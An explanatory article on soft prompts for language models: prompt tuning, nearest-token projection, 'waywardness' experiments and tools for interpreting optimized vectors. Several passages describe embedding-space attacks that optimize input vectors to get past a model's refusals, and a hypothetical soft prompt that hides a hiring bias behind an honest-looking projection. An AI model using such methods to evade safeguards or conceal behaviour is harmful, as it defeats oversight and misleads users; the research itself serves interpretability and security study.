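# Soft prompts and embedding-space attacks: what optimized input vectors do to language models and what they can be said to mean

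## How a language model can be given inputs that no text produces

A soft prompt is a sequence of one or more vectors, found by numerical optimization, that replaces or accompanies ordinary text in a language model's input. Without changing the model's parameters, the right soft prompt can make the model sort film reviews by sentiment, do better at competition mathematics, answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or recite a given passage word for word. Engineers took up soft prompts in 2021 as a way to adapt a model to each new job with fewer resources than retraining. Security researchers have since used the same technique to get past a model's refusals (an embedding-space attack), and others use it to find out what a model is able to do. The vectors affect the model much as a written prompt would, but people can't read them, so what they mean, if anything, is an open question. The proposed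 answers depend on how a model takes in text.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is typically a few thousand. It stores these vectors as the rows of a table called the embedding matrix E, which has d columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. A token's row is called its token embedding, and it is the same wherever the token appears, because context only enters later, when the model's layers mix information between positions.

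Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write the lookup as a matrix product. A token is represented as a row of V entries, all 0 except for a single 1, and multiplying this row by E gives the token's row of E. A text of L tokens becomes a matrix with L rows and d columns, and the rest of the model depends on the text only through this matrix. In the symbols used here, *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) writes the model as h(X) = g(XE), where X holds the tokens and g is everything after the embedding layer.

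The function g accepts any matrix of real numbers with d columns, whether or not the rows came from E. Text can only produce rows of E, so it reaches only V points of the embedding space, the space of all vectors of d numbers. Open-weight models have public parameters, so anyone who runs one on their own machine can skip the lookup and supply any rows they like. A company that sells access to its model through a text box performs the lookup itself, so its customers can only supply tokens.

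A hard prompt is made of actual tokens, so its owner can always write it out. Other input vectors are harder to turn into text, because a vector that is not in the embedding table belongs to no token. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this difficulty to keep a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's conversation) secret. The operator replaces the prompt with optimized vectors that preserve its effect but have no accurate rendering as text.

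### Prompt tuning

The standard way to find such vectors is prompt tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, start from a trained model and a set of examples, each an input text x together with the output y that the model ought to give, say a film review and the word "positive". They choose a prompt length p and fill a matrix P, with p rows and d columns, with starting values. In each training step the tokens of x pass through E as usual, the rows of P go in front of the result, and the model processes the combined matrix and assigns a probability to the correct output. The loss for one example is the negative logarithm of that probability,

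L(P) = −Σ log Pr(yₜ | P, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of y. It is zero when the model gives the correct output with certainty, and it grows as the probability falls. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for working out how a network's output responds to small changes, then gives the slope of the average loss with respect to every number in P, and the optimizer moves those numbers a little way downhill. Lester and colleagues repeat this for 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each.

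Training changes only P. The model is called frozen because its embedding matrix and the weights in every later layer stay fixed. Calculating the slopes still means working back through all those layers, so the method needs the model's weights and not just its answers. It also needs a continuous input. A row of P can move by any amount in any direction, but the word "cat" cannot be moved a thousandth of the way toward "dog". Prefix tuning, a variant Li and Liang published the same year, adds trained vectors at every layer of the network instead of only at the input.

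Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google language models, using SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of English-language understanding. As the models grew, its performance approached that of retraining all the weights, and matched it at 11 billion parameters. A five-vector prompt for that model consists of 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per vector, and even a single vector gave strong results. In the smaller models, prompts that started as random numbers did worse than those that started as embeddings of common words, and those that started as embeddings of the task's answer words did best. These differences disappeared in the largest model.

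The method has also worked on much newer models. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in mathematics, coding or software-agent work. They tested whether a soft prompt of up to 256 vectors could give the earlier model the skill of the later one. In 22 of 23 settings, the prompt recovered at least 90 percent of the gain. These percentages are probably too high because, as the researchers acknowledge, they chose the best training checkpoint by its score on the test. In a separate series of experiments on one mathematics model, 2 vectors recovered 51 percent of the gain, 8 recovered 74 percent and 32 recovered 90 percent. Adding more vectors helped little.

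### Nearest-token projection

Given a trained vector p, the obvious way to read it is to find the token whose embedding lies closest and print that token. Doing this for every vector of a soft prompt turns it into a string of text. This is nearest-token projection, and "closest" can mean at least three things. Writing e for a token embedding and ‖e‖ for its length, one can pick the token with

- the largest dot product, p·e = Σ pᵢeᵢ;
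- the largest cosine, p·e / (‖p‖ ‖e‖), which compares directions only;
- the smallest squared Euclidean distance, ‖p − e‖² = Σ (pᵢ − eᵢ)².

Khashabi and colleagues project by dot product, which many language models also use to score candidate tokens in their last layer. Lester and colleagues use cosine. Khashabi and colleagues also include the squared distance, divided by the length of the prompt, in their training loss to pull a soft prompt toward a text they chose.

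The choice can decide the answer. Take a toy model with two dimensions and three tokens, and a trained vector p = (1, 1):

| Token | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (6, 1) | 7 | 0.81 | 25 |
| seven | (3, 3) | 6 | 1.00 | 8 |
| cold | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The best-matching token is "river" by dot product, "seven" by cosine similarity and "cold" by Euclidean distance. For an input vector p and a token embedding e, ‖p − e‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖e‖² − 2p·e. Since ‖p‖² is the same for every token, the dot product and the distance can disagree only because ‖e‖ varies. Longer embeddings tend to do better by dot product and worse by distance, while cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. If all token embeddings were equally long, the three measures would always agree.

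The procedure always returns a token, whichever measure is used and however far away that token is. Zhang and colleagues compared the soft prompts of six models with the token embeddings from which training had started. For between 84 and 100 percent of the vectors, the starting token was still the nearest one. But in five of the six models, the median cosine between a vector and its starting token had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34, an angle of 70 degrees or more. Both results are possible because almost any two directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 is enough to make a token the nearest in the vocabulary.

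*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a set of experiments on a researcher's own website, reports cosines of only about 0.09 for the best-matching tokens of a soft prompt on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. A rough calculation suggests that if some 260,000 token embeddings pointed in random directions in some 2,500 dimensions, the best match for an arbitrary vector would also have a cosine near 0.09 by chance. Real token embeddings do not point in random directions, so this figure is only a guide, but a "nearest token" with a cosine that low carries very little information.

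### Two senses of "off-manifold"

Researchers often describe soft prompts as lying off the manifold of natural language, meaning that the vectors are unlike the inputs that text produces. This description combines two claims, one much easier to establish than the other.

In the weak sense, a vector is off-manifold if it is not a token embedding. Almost every vector qualifies, because there are only finitely many token embeddings and a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of matching one. Even a vector that differs from the embedding of "cat" in the eighth decimal place qualifies, although the model will in practice treat the two alike. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) adds that the token embeddings are so sparse that a soft prompt will usually lie far from the nearest one. It also conjectures that the model's behaviour between them is jagged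 and hard to predict, because the model is trained only on token embeddings. This conjecture may be true, but it does not follow from the sparseness.

A soft prompt is off-manifold in the strong sense if it produces internal states that no text produces. These states are the vectors that each layer of the model computes from the vectors it receives. An unusual input may well lead to ordinary internal states, so testing whether a soft prompt is off-manifold in this sense requires measuring the states it produces.

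*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* measures how unusual a model's internal states become when it is given a soft prompt. The experimenter trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B respond as if it had received the instruction "Be concise," then tested the resulting states with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a small number of components at a time. Because it learns from the states that natural text causes, it rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. At layer 17, in the middle of the model, its error on the soft prompt was roughly 50 times its error on random tokens. When the experimenter instead trained the vectors inside short phrases such as "Be ___.", the error fell back toward the level for random tokens. The vectors were not token embeddings in either case, so they were off-manifold in the weak sense both times.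 Judging by this test, only the vectors trained without a surrounding phrase were also off-manifold in the strong sense.

A soft prompt for answering in Spanish strayed much less to begin with, so the size of the effect depends on the target behaviour. These results come from one small model and three target behaviours. A large reconstruction error also does not prove that no text could produce the same state. It shows only that the state differs from those the autoencoder was trained on.

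Later papers often cite the workshop paper *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) for the claim that soft prompts are unlike language. It reports that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. Bailey and colleagues conclude that comparing a soft prompt directly with text may mislead, and that an attacker might use soft prompts to manipulate a deployed model as long as nobody can interpret them. Their finding is about where the vectors lie at the input, so it leaves the strong sense open but supports a substantive version of the weak sense, in which the vectors differ from the token embeddings and also lie outside the region where those embeddings cluster. *Prompts have evil twins* cites the paper for this weaker claim, as showing that soft prompts are out of distribution relative to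 the token embeddings of the vocabulary.

Soft prompts may also have no characteristic location in the embedding space. Lester and colleagues had found evidence against distinct regions. The tokens nearest to one of their trained vectors tended to have related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while random vectors showed no such pattern. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) offer a way to reconcile the two results in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*. They trained 20-vector prompts for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with different starting values and learning rates. Some combinations produced vectors among the token embeddings, and others produced vectors well outside them. The prompts performed equally well either way, although those that started far out took longer to train.

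Their evidence on location comes largely from two-dimensional plots, which can hide a good deal about a space with many more dimensions. But Zhang and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. GPT-OSS was the exception among their six models. Its vectors kept a cosine of 0.999 with their starting tokens, and a soft prompt for that model still recovered more than 90 percent of the gain in mathematics. Cosine does not measure changes in length, so the vectors may have moved more than this number suggests. The position of a soft prompt therefore probably depends at least as much on how it was trained as on what it does.

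### What a vector is optimized to do

The loss function above doesn't specify which inputs and outputs to use, and people use it for different purposes. Lester and colleagues optimize a single P over many examples of a task. P must also work on new examples, so it cannot succeed by storing the answers. Training P to imitate a known instruction, as in the "Be concise." experiment, is similar, except that the target outputs are the model's own responses to the instruction.

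In an embedding-space attack, x is a request and y is a response that the developers trained the model to withhold, or the opening words of one. The attack succeeds if the model complies with the request. The attacker can optimize new vectors for each request, and the vectors don't need to work for anything else.

The third use optimizes the vectors to make the frozen model reproduce one exact text y, possibly with no x at all. The post *Soft prompts for evaluation* notes that one optimized vector is enough to make even a small model repeat a single token over and over, while a longer string may take more vectors. A single vector that reproduces a whole passage is called a crammed vector. This use has no new cases on which to test the prompt, and a perfect score shows only that the vector and the model together determine the text. Conclusions about meaning drawn from one of these uses may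 not hold for another, so they should be checked for each use.

This work has led to three views of what we can learn from an optimized vector. The first is that the vector's apparent meaning is unreliable. Khashabi and colleagues found soft prompts that perform one task while their nearest tokens describe a different or even contrary one, which they call waywardness. The second is that the problem is nearest-token projection, and that better tools can read the vectors. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) try to do this in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* with a model trained to put soft prompts into words. The third is that the vector mostly reveals what the model already contains. This view draws on the argument of Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, that such methods can bring out existing skills but cannot teach tasks that need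 new patterns of attention. It also underlies Nordby's (2025) proposal to use soft prompts to evaluate a model's capabilities.

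## The view that nearest tokens do not show what a vector does

The main evidence against reading a soft prompt by its nearest tokens comes from Khashabi and colleagues' work on waywardness. They claim that for any task and any text, there is a soft prompt that makes the model perform the task well and whose nearest tokens spell out that text.

They put the claim as a formal hypothesis. Let ℓ(P) be a model's average loss on the test examples of a task when it receives the soft prompt P, and let P* be the best soft prompt of the same length for that task. The hypothesis is that for every prompt length L, every model and every dataset there is a small number Δ such that, for any text T of L tokens, some soft prompt P of L vectors meets two conditions:

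- |ℓ(P) − ℓ(P*)| < Δ, which means that P does the task almost as well as P*;
- the nearest-token projection of P is exactly T.

The text T can be a line of code, a sentence about sheep, or an instruction to do the opposite of what P makes the model do.

The hypothesis is substantive mainly because it requires Δ to be small. A vocabulary of V tokens allows only V^L texts of length L, a huge but finite number. If at least one soft prompt projects to each of these texts, there is a largest gap in loss among those prompts, and any Δ above that gap satisfies the hypothesis. Some Δ therefore exists almost automatically, and only experiments can show whether it is small.

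### Training a prompt to read as something else

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues add the squared distance from T to the usual loss:

ℓ′(P) = ℓ(P) + γ ‖P − TE‖² / L

TE is the matrix of token embeddings for the target text T, and γ weights the distance. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a very large γ keeps the vectors at the embeddings of the target text and the model does the task badly. Most of the experiments use γ = 0.01.

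Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. They chose five classification datasets and 62 target texts unrelated to any of them. Thirty-two of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They ran each pairing of dataset and target text with three random seeds, for a total of 930 runs, and compared the results with ordinary soft prompts of the same length. They scored the projection by F1 word overlap, which ignores punctuation, articles and inflection and is 100 percent when the projected words match the target words.

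| Dataset | What the model classifies | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy with target text (%) | Relative loss (%) | Word overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | News stories by topic | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
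| TREC | Questions by type of answer | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

An overlap of 94 percent or more usually meant that one word was wrong. So a soft prompt can sort film reviews correctly nine times out of ten even when its nearest tokens match an instruction for a different task almost word for word.

The target text did make some difference. On all five datasets, accuracy fell more when the target was an instruction for another task than when it was a random sentence. On SST-5, for example, the relative loss was 3.3 percent for instructions and 0.7 percent for random sentences. Perhaps vectors close to an instruction still make the model slightly more likely to follow it, and training has to counteract that effect. Khashabi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the nearest tokens still have some influence on what the prompt does.

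Length mattered more. With targets of only four tokens on AGNews, the overlap stayed below 60 percent, probably because the whole task depends on four vectors, which must therefore move further from their tokens. From about 14 tokens upward, the overlap was nearly complete and accuracy fell only slightly. The hypothesis covers every length, but the evidence for it is weak for very short prompts.

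The trick was easier with larger models. On SST-2, with γ adjusted to keep the overlap above 98 percent, the relative loss was 1.2 percent for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), between 0.5 and 0.7 percent for the two middle sizes, and 0.2 percent for the largest (1.5 billion). This trend comes from one dataset and four sizes of one model, all very small by current standards, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to go away with scale.

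Khashabi and colleagues also tested whether a soft prompt does better when its target text describes the task correctly. They wrote five accurate descriptions for each task and repeated the experiment. The average relative loss in accuracy was about 1.5 percent, the same as for irrelevant texts. They take this as further evidence that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because irrelevant texts reduced accuracy so little that accurate descriptions had almost nothing to improve on. The results also varied widely between tasks, with accurate descriptions doing better than irrelevant texts on TREC (a loss of 0.5 percent against 2.3) and worse on Subj (4.1 against 1.5). The comparison does show that a reader can't use a soft prompt's accuracy to tell whether its projection describes the task correctly.

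### Why one token covers so many vectors

Nearest-token projection discards a great deal of information. There are finitely many tokens and infinitely many vectors, so many vectors must project to the same token. Khashabi and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under any true distance, such as the Euclidean one, a whole ball of vectors around each token projects to that token. This is because any vector within half the distance from a token to its closest neighbour is nearer to that token than to any other. The tokens divide the embedding space into regions, and projection shows only which region a vector is in.

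This matters because the model need not treat all the vectors in a region alike. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1), and a unit in the next layer fires whenever the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. On ordinary text this unit works as a detector for "bad", since it fires for (0, 1) and not for (1, 0).

Suppose the model now receives the vector (0.9, 0.8). Its dot product is 0.9 with "good" and 0.8 with "bad", so its nearest token is "good". Cosine and Euclidean distance give the same answer because the two embeddings have the same length. But the vector's second coordinate, 0.8, is above the threshold, so the unit fires, as it does for "bad".

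The projection changes from "good" to "bad" where the two coordinates are equal, while the unit's output changes where the second coordinate passes 0.5. Training on text does not align these boundaries, because text supplies only the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a threshold of 0.2 or 0.9 would treat them the same way as 0.5. The mismatch does not require the jagged behaviour between token embeddings that *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* conjectures, since a single straight boundary in the wrong place can cause it.

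The vector (0.9, 0.8) also differs from "bad" in its effect. If a second unit fires when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5, the vector activates both units, which neither token can do. Since no token has the same effect, it would be a mistake in this case to ask which token the vector stands for.

A real model has thousands of dimensions and many layers. Khashabi and colleagues argue that depth adds to the problem, because soft prompts enter before the first layer and each later layer can build on small differences in the input. They cite theoretical work on the expressive power of deep networks and their own result on model size. The result on model size is weaker evidence, because the larger versions of GPT-2 are wider as well as deeper, and the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width.

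### The same effect in image models

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, tested how much room there is inside a token's region. They used three models that combine text and images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates pictures from descriptions, OWL-v2 finds objects in pictures, and a classifier from the Data Filtering Networks project matches pictures with labels. Each has a text encoder, a network that processes the prompt before the rest of the model uses it. They replaced a word in the prompt with an embedding and optimized it on eight pictures of an object until the model could draw, find or recognize that object.

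On GPT-2, Khashabi and colleagues penalized vectors for moving away from the target text, but a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty. Trabucco and colleagues set a stricter constraint. Each embedding started at an ordinary word, the anchor, and could move at most a fraction δ of the distance between the anchor and its closest neighbour. For δ up to 0.5, the embedding stays within the ball from the proof above, so the anchor is always its nearest token by Euclidean distance. In the toy example, "good" and "bad" are about 1.41 apart, so the limit at δ = 0.5 would be 0.71. The vector (1, 0.6) is within that limit of "good" and still sets off the detector for "bad".

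They trained 4,800 embeddings, covering 40 objects from four standard image datasets, ten anchors for each object, four values of δ between 0.1 and 1, and all three models. Performance levelled off at δ = 0.5, so the models gained nothing from letting the embedding leave the anchor's ball. An embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Using the object's name as the anchor instead of an unrelated word made no major difference, which matches the result for accurate task descriptions on GPT-2.

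These experiments also suggest where in the network the meaning changes. In one case the anchor was "strawberry" and the object was a sombrero. When the researchers passed the output of the text encoder's early layers to the image generator, it produced strawberries. With all 24 layers, it produced sombreros. So the early layers processed the embedding much like its nearest token, and the later layers moved the result toward the object. Plots of the internal states showed a similar pattern in the other models. These results support the claim about later layers more directly than the comparison of GPT-2 sizes does.

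A trained embedding might still have a meaning of its own, like a new word that any model could learn to use. To test this, Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's embedding space to another's, using more than 40,000 words that the models share. The map preserved ordinary words almost perfectly, even with a little random noise added, but mostly failed on trained embeddings. They then trained another 1,200 embeddings without any limit on distance and moved them between models. The best result came from moving embeddings from a classification model to a picture-generation model on one dataset, where they kept 84 percent of the performance of embeddings trained directly for the second model. For the other five pairings of models, the best figures ranged from 26 to 59 percent.

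Trabucco and colleagues conclude that the embeddings resemble adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a network produce mistakes. Most of their results fit this comparison, but the 84 percent does not. It came from common things like cats and trains, and some of what the embedding encoded about them must have had the same meaning in both models. Finer details, such as the look of a particular toy, were lost.

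### Whether any text will do

The hypothesis covers every text, and Khashabi and colleagues project by dot product. These two choices do not quite fit together. Add two tokens to the example above, "the" at (−1, −1) and "okay" at (0.2, 0.1). The embedding of "okay" is a weighted average of the other three:

(0.2, 0.1) = 13/30 · (1, 0) + 10/30 · (0, 1) + 7/30 · (−1, −1)

For any vector p, the dot product of p with "okay" is then the same weighted average of its dot products with "good", "bad" and "the". An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so "okay" never has the highest score, and no soft prompt can project to a text that contains it. Even the embedding of "okay" projects to "good", because its dot product with "good" is 0.2 and its dot product with itself is 0.05.

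A token whose embedding lies strictly inside the convex hull of the token embeddings (the set of all their weighted averages) can never have the highest dot product with a nonzero vector. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved this for the last layer of a language model. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so the result also applies to projecting its soft prompts onto tokens by dot product.

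The proof about regions does not rule this out, because it assumes a true distance and the dot product is not one. Khashabi and colleagues set such measures aside as unnatural or degenerate cases, although they use one for projection in their own experiments. Their second proof covers all but a negligible share of the possible ways to assign vectors to tokens, but it leaves open whether the dot product with a particular vocabulary is one of the exceptions. Most of the argument can easily be adapted to the dot product. If a token has the strictly highest dot product for one vector, it also has the highest for all vectors close enough to that one, and for the same vector at any greater length. A token at a corner of the hull therefore has a whole region, while a token inside the hull has none.

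How often this matters depends on the model. Using an approximate test, Demeter and colleagues found thousands of trapped words in small models with 50 to 200 dimensions, and fewer as the number of dimensions grew. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* and found no trapped tokens in seven language models, including the smallest GPT-2. They did find some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare fragments that an ordinary sentence would not contain.

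Grivas and colleagues did not test GPT-2 Large, but it has more dimensions than the smallest version, so it probably has no trapped tokens either. The hypothesis therefore does not hold for every possible model, but on this point it probably holds for the models in the experiments. Projecting by Euclidean distance avoids the problem, since every token is then nearest to its own embedding.

### What ordinary soft prompts project to

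More seriously, these experiments show only that misleading soft prompts exist. Khashabi and colleagues started every search at the embeddings of the target text and added a penalty for moving away from them, which is why projecting the vectors to their nearest tokens recovered that text. Someone who trains a soft prompt in the usual way does neither of these things deliberately, and can't tell from these results how far to trust the nearest tokens.

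The paper makes one observation about ordinary soft prompts, without measurements. Different starting points lead to different soft prompts, and these project to "seemingly irrelevant" tokens. The starting points may explain why. Zhang and colleagues found that most trained vectors stay closest to the token they started from. Training often begins at randomly chosen common words, and the projection may then largely return those words. Since they are unrelated to the task, the projection is useless, but it would mislead only a reader who didn't know where the training had started.

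In a few of the paper's examples, however, the nearest tokens do fit the task. One target for SST-5 was a sentence about people who are not "passive sheep". In a run where the overlap fell short of 100 percent, "passive" had become "terrible", a natural label for a bad film review, and accuracy was 53.6 percent instead of 51.2. "Terrible" also appeared when the target was a line of code. On AGNews, which sorts news by topic, the stray words included "Category" and "Messi", a footballer's name. Khashabi and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate different degrees of overlap, so they can't show how common such words are. But they suggest that when the vectors differ from the imposed text, they sometimes move toward words that fit the task. Other researchers have found soft prompts whose nearest tokens describe the task quite well.

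Later work tends to state the finding more strongly. Kongsomjit and colleagues cite it as showing that nearest-token projections are "often misleading", but it shows only that misleading projections exist, not that they are common. They also cite Bailey and colleagues' result that soft prompts lie in different regions from natural language. That result is better understood as a separate problem, because a wayward prompt acts differently from its tokens despite lying close to them. There was already little reason to expect a vector far from every token to act like the nearest one.

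### When something selects for a misleading text

Misleading prompts can matter even if they are rare, when a person or a program is looking for them. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking résumés by merit. The prompt disadvantages applicants from a minority group, whether or not the company intended this. To reassure its customers, the company shows them the nearest-token projection, which reads as a fair description of the task. The customers try the prompt on a few résumés, none from that group, and see nothing wrong.

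Building such a prompt requires no new technique. The company would use the same loss as before, with biased rankings as the desired outputs and the fair description as T. The GPT-2 experiments involved classifying short texts, not hiding a bias, so they don't show how well this would work. They do show that an honest-looking projection reduces accuracy very little. A 2026 attack on open-weight models uses the same freedom to get past refusals without changing the projected text.

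Misleading prompts can also arise without bad intent. One way to look for a good hard prompt is to search the continuous space for a vector sequence that performs the task well and has a fluent projection. Khashabi and colleagues point out that the search can satisfy both criteria with a sequence whose projection is readable but unrelated to the task. They expect a similar problem when people use gradients to work out what a model responds to. Optimizing an input until a question-answering model outputs "Joe Biden" may well produce an input that is neither fluent nor about Joe Biden. They note that extra constraints help, such as allowing a colour word to change only into another colour word.

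For customers who can run the model themselves, a better check than reading the projection is to enter the projected text as an ordinary prompt and compare its rankings with the soft prompt's. Any difference must come from something the projection leaves out, but the comparison does not show what. To find the bias, customers would still have to test the soft prompt on résumés from the people it harms.

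## The view that soft prompts can be read with better tools

Nearest-token projection could fail even on a soft prompt with a clear meaning. It treats each vector separately, while the model's layers combine them. It matches each vector to one token, so a seven-vector prompt gets seven tokens, too few for most instructions. It also works at the input, before any layer has processed the vectors. In Trabucco and colleagues' experiment with the strawberry and the sombrero, the sombrero appeared only after the later layers had processed the input.

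The vectors evidently contain information the model can use. If a soft prompt makes the model sort thousands of unfamiliar film reviews correctly, the resulting internal states must differ from those produced by a prompt for sorting news stories. A tool that starts from those states, or uses the model's own ability to process the vectors, might therefore be able to interpret the soft prompt when a lookup in the token table fails.

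Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a theoretical reason for optimism in one special case. Suppose the training outputs came from the same model under a written system prompt s*. The expected loss of any other system prompt s on those outputs is then

L(s) = H + D(s*, s).

H is the average unpredictability of the responses under s*, and it doesn't depend on s. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's response probabilities under s differ from those under s*. D is never negative, and it is zero when s is s*. Hu and colleagues argue that, under mild conditions on the model's weights, no other text makes it zero. With unlimited data, the original prompt would therefore have a lower loss than any other text, even if the responses never mention its subject.

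This result gives no practical way to find that text, and other texts may have almost the same loss. It also doesn't cover ordinary tasks, where people wrote the outputs and there is no original prompt to recover.

### Training prompts to be readable

One approach is to train soft prompts to be readable. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* counts a prompt as interpretable if its projected text is faithful (it captures what the vectors do) and scrutable (a person can understand it). The paper proposes three measures of faithfulness: the distance between the vectors and their nearest tokens, the change in the model's outputs when the text replaces the vectors, and the change in task performance. A prompt can do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, Khashabi and colleagues' wayward prompts lie close to their nearest tokens but affect the model differently than those tokens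 do.

For scrutability, the paper uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, here GPT2-XL. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The joint objective is

J(P) = L(P) + λ · perplexity(text of P),

where L is the task loss and λ sets the penalty for unlikely text.

The researchers planned to minimize this with PEZ, a method that projects the vectors to tokens at every step, calculates the gradient at those tokens and uses it to update the unprojected vectors. PEZ failed before they added perplexity. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a small T5 model scored 38 percent with PEZ's best prompt, the same as with no prompt, and 62 percent with an ordinary soft prompt. The researchers switched to RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a generator of hard prompts, and added perplexity to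 its reward. They tested it with DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the film reviews of SST-2.

| What the reward included | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 15 tokens | A 5-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | 0.78 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and a little perplexity | 0.71 | 0.69 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Perplexity only | 0.50 | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |

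The paper concludes that there is a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, but this experiment can't support a claim that strong. Accuracy in the last row is at chance because the reward didn't depend on the task. The five-token prompt in the middle row was ten points less accurate than the first and no more informative. The experiment measured how much accuracy fell when the words were made more predictable, but the more predictable words were not more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that perplexity may be a poor proxy for scrutability. In a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in another style, a perplexity penalty lowered the content score by only about 10 percent. Individual words became easier to recognize, but the prompts still didn't read as instructions.

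The experiment also suggests that projection alone doesn't explain why optimized prompts are hard to read. RLPrompt produces hard prompts, so the model received exactly "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with no projection involved. Yet a reader would learn nothing about film reviews from those words. A better tool would have to show what a prompt does to the model, not just find more accurate words for its vectors.

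### Asking the model for a description

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, try to do this with a method called InSPEcT. It adapts Patchscopes, a general technique for reading a model's internal states by copying them into a different prompt. InSPEcT has four steps:

1. Run the frozen model on the soft prompt and save the internal state at each of its positions after some layer ℓ.
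2. Write a second prompt that describes a few other classification tasks with their labels, such as identifying emotions as joy, sadness, anger or fear. End it with a row of placeholder x's, one for each vector of the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on this second prompt, but at some layer ℓ* replace the placeholders' states with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

The examples in the second prompt lead the model to produce another task description, and only the copied states in the prompt can indicate which task to describe. The description can be any length, and the model can draw on all the vectors together.

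Ramati and colleagues tested this on three Llama models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They started with the five classification datasets that Khashabi and colleagues had used, but left TREC out of the results because its soft prompts had low accuracy and low-quality descriptions. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts, three each with 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies during training. They scored each description by the share of the task's labels it contained and by its word overlap with eight to ten reference descriptions. Four graduate students also rated 218 descriptions, and their ratings correlated moderately with the overlap scores (rank correlation of 0.66).

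The best descriptions contained every label and had overlap scores of 0.8 to 0.9. For example, a 14-vector prompt for SST-2 produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". On the 7-billion-parameter model, descriptions improved with the accuracy and length of the soft prompts. The other models showed similar trends, apart from a small drop at the highest accuracies on the 8-billion-parameter model.

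Ramati and colleagues take this as evidence that descriptions become more faithful as performance rises. But their scores measure how well each description matches the task, not how well it matches what the vectors do. As a soft prompt gets better at its task, what its vectors do should get closer to the task, so a faithful method would produce this trend. The trend also makes it unlikely that the model writes the same description regardless of the vectors. However, accuracy and description quality both rise during training, so the trend can't show that one depends on the other.

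Kongsomjit and colleagues dispute the link because they got good descriptions from inaccurate soft prompts, using a different method described below. One prompt labeled sentences as pity, empathy, compassion, mercy or sorrow with only 41 percent accuracy, but their method recovered all five labels from it. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Guessing among five equally common labels would be right only 20 percent of the time, so a prompt with 41 percent accuracy can still carry a lot of information about the task.

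The fluency of these descriptions, and perhaps some of their content, may come from the model that generates them. After several examples of classification tasks, a model may well output sentiment analysis next. To test this, Ramati and colleagues replaced the examples with an empty prompt or with the nonsense text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", and the correct labels still appeared. With an empty prompt, the states from an AG News soft prompt produced a list that included world, business, technology and sports, but also fashion, travel and gaming, which the label score doesn't penalize. States from an SST-2 prompt produced a passage about a reviewer who loved a film. These are selected outputs, with no figures for how often they occur, but the passage about the film reviewer is hard to explain unless the soft prompt supplied the subject.

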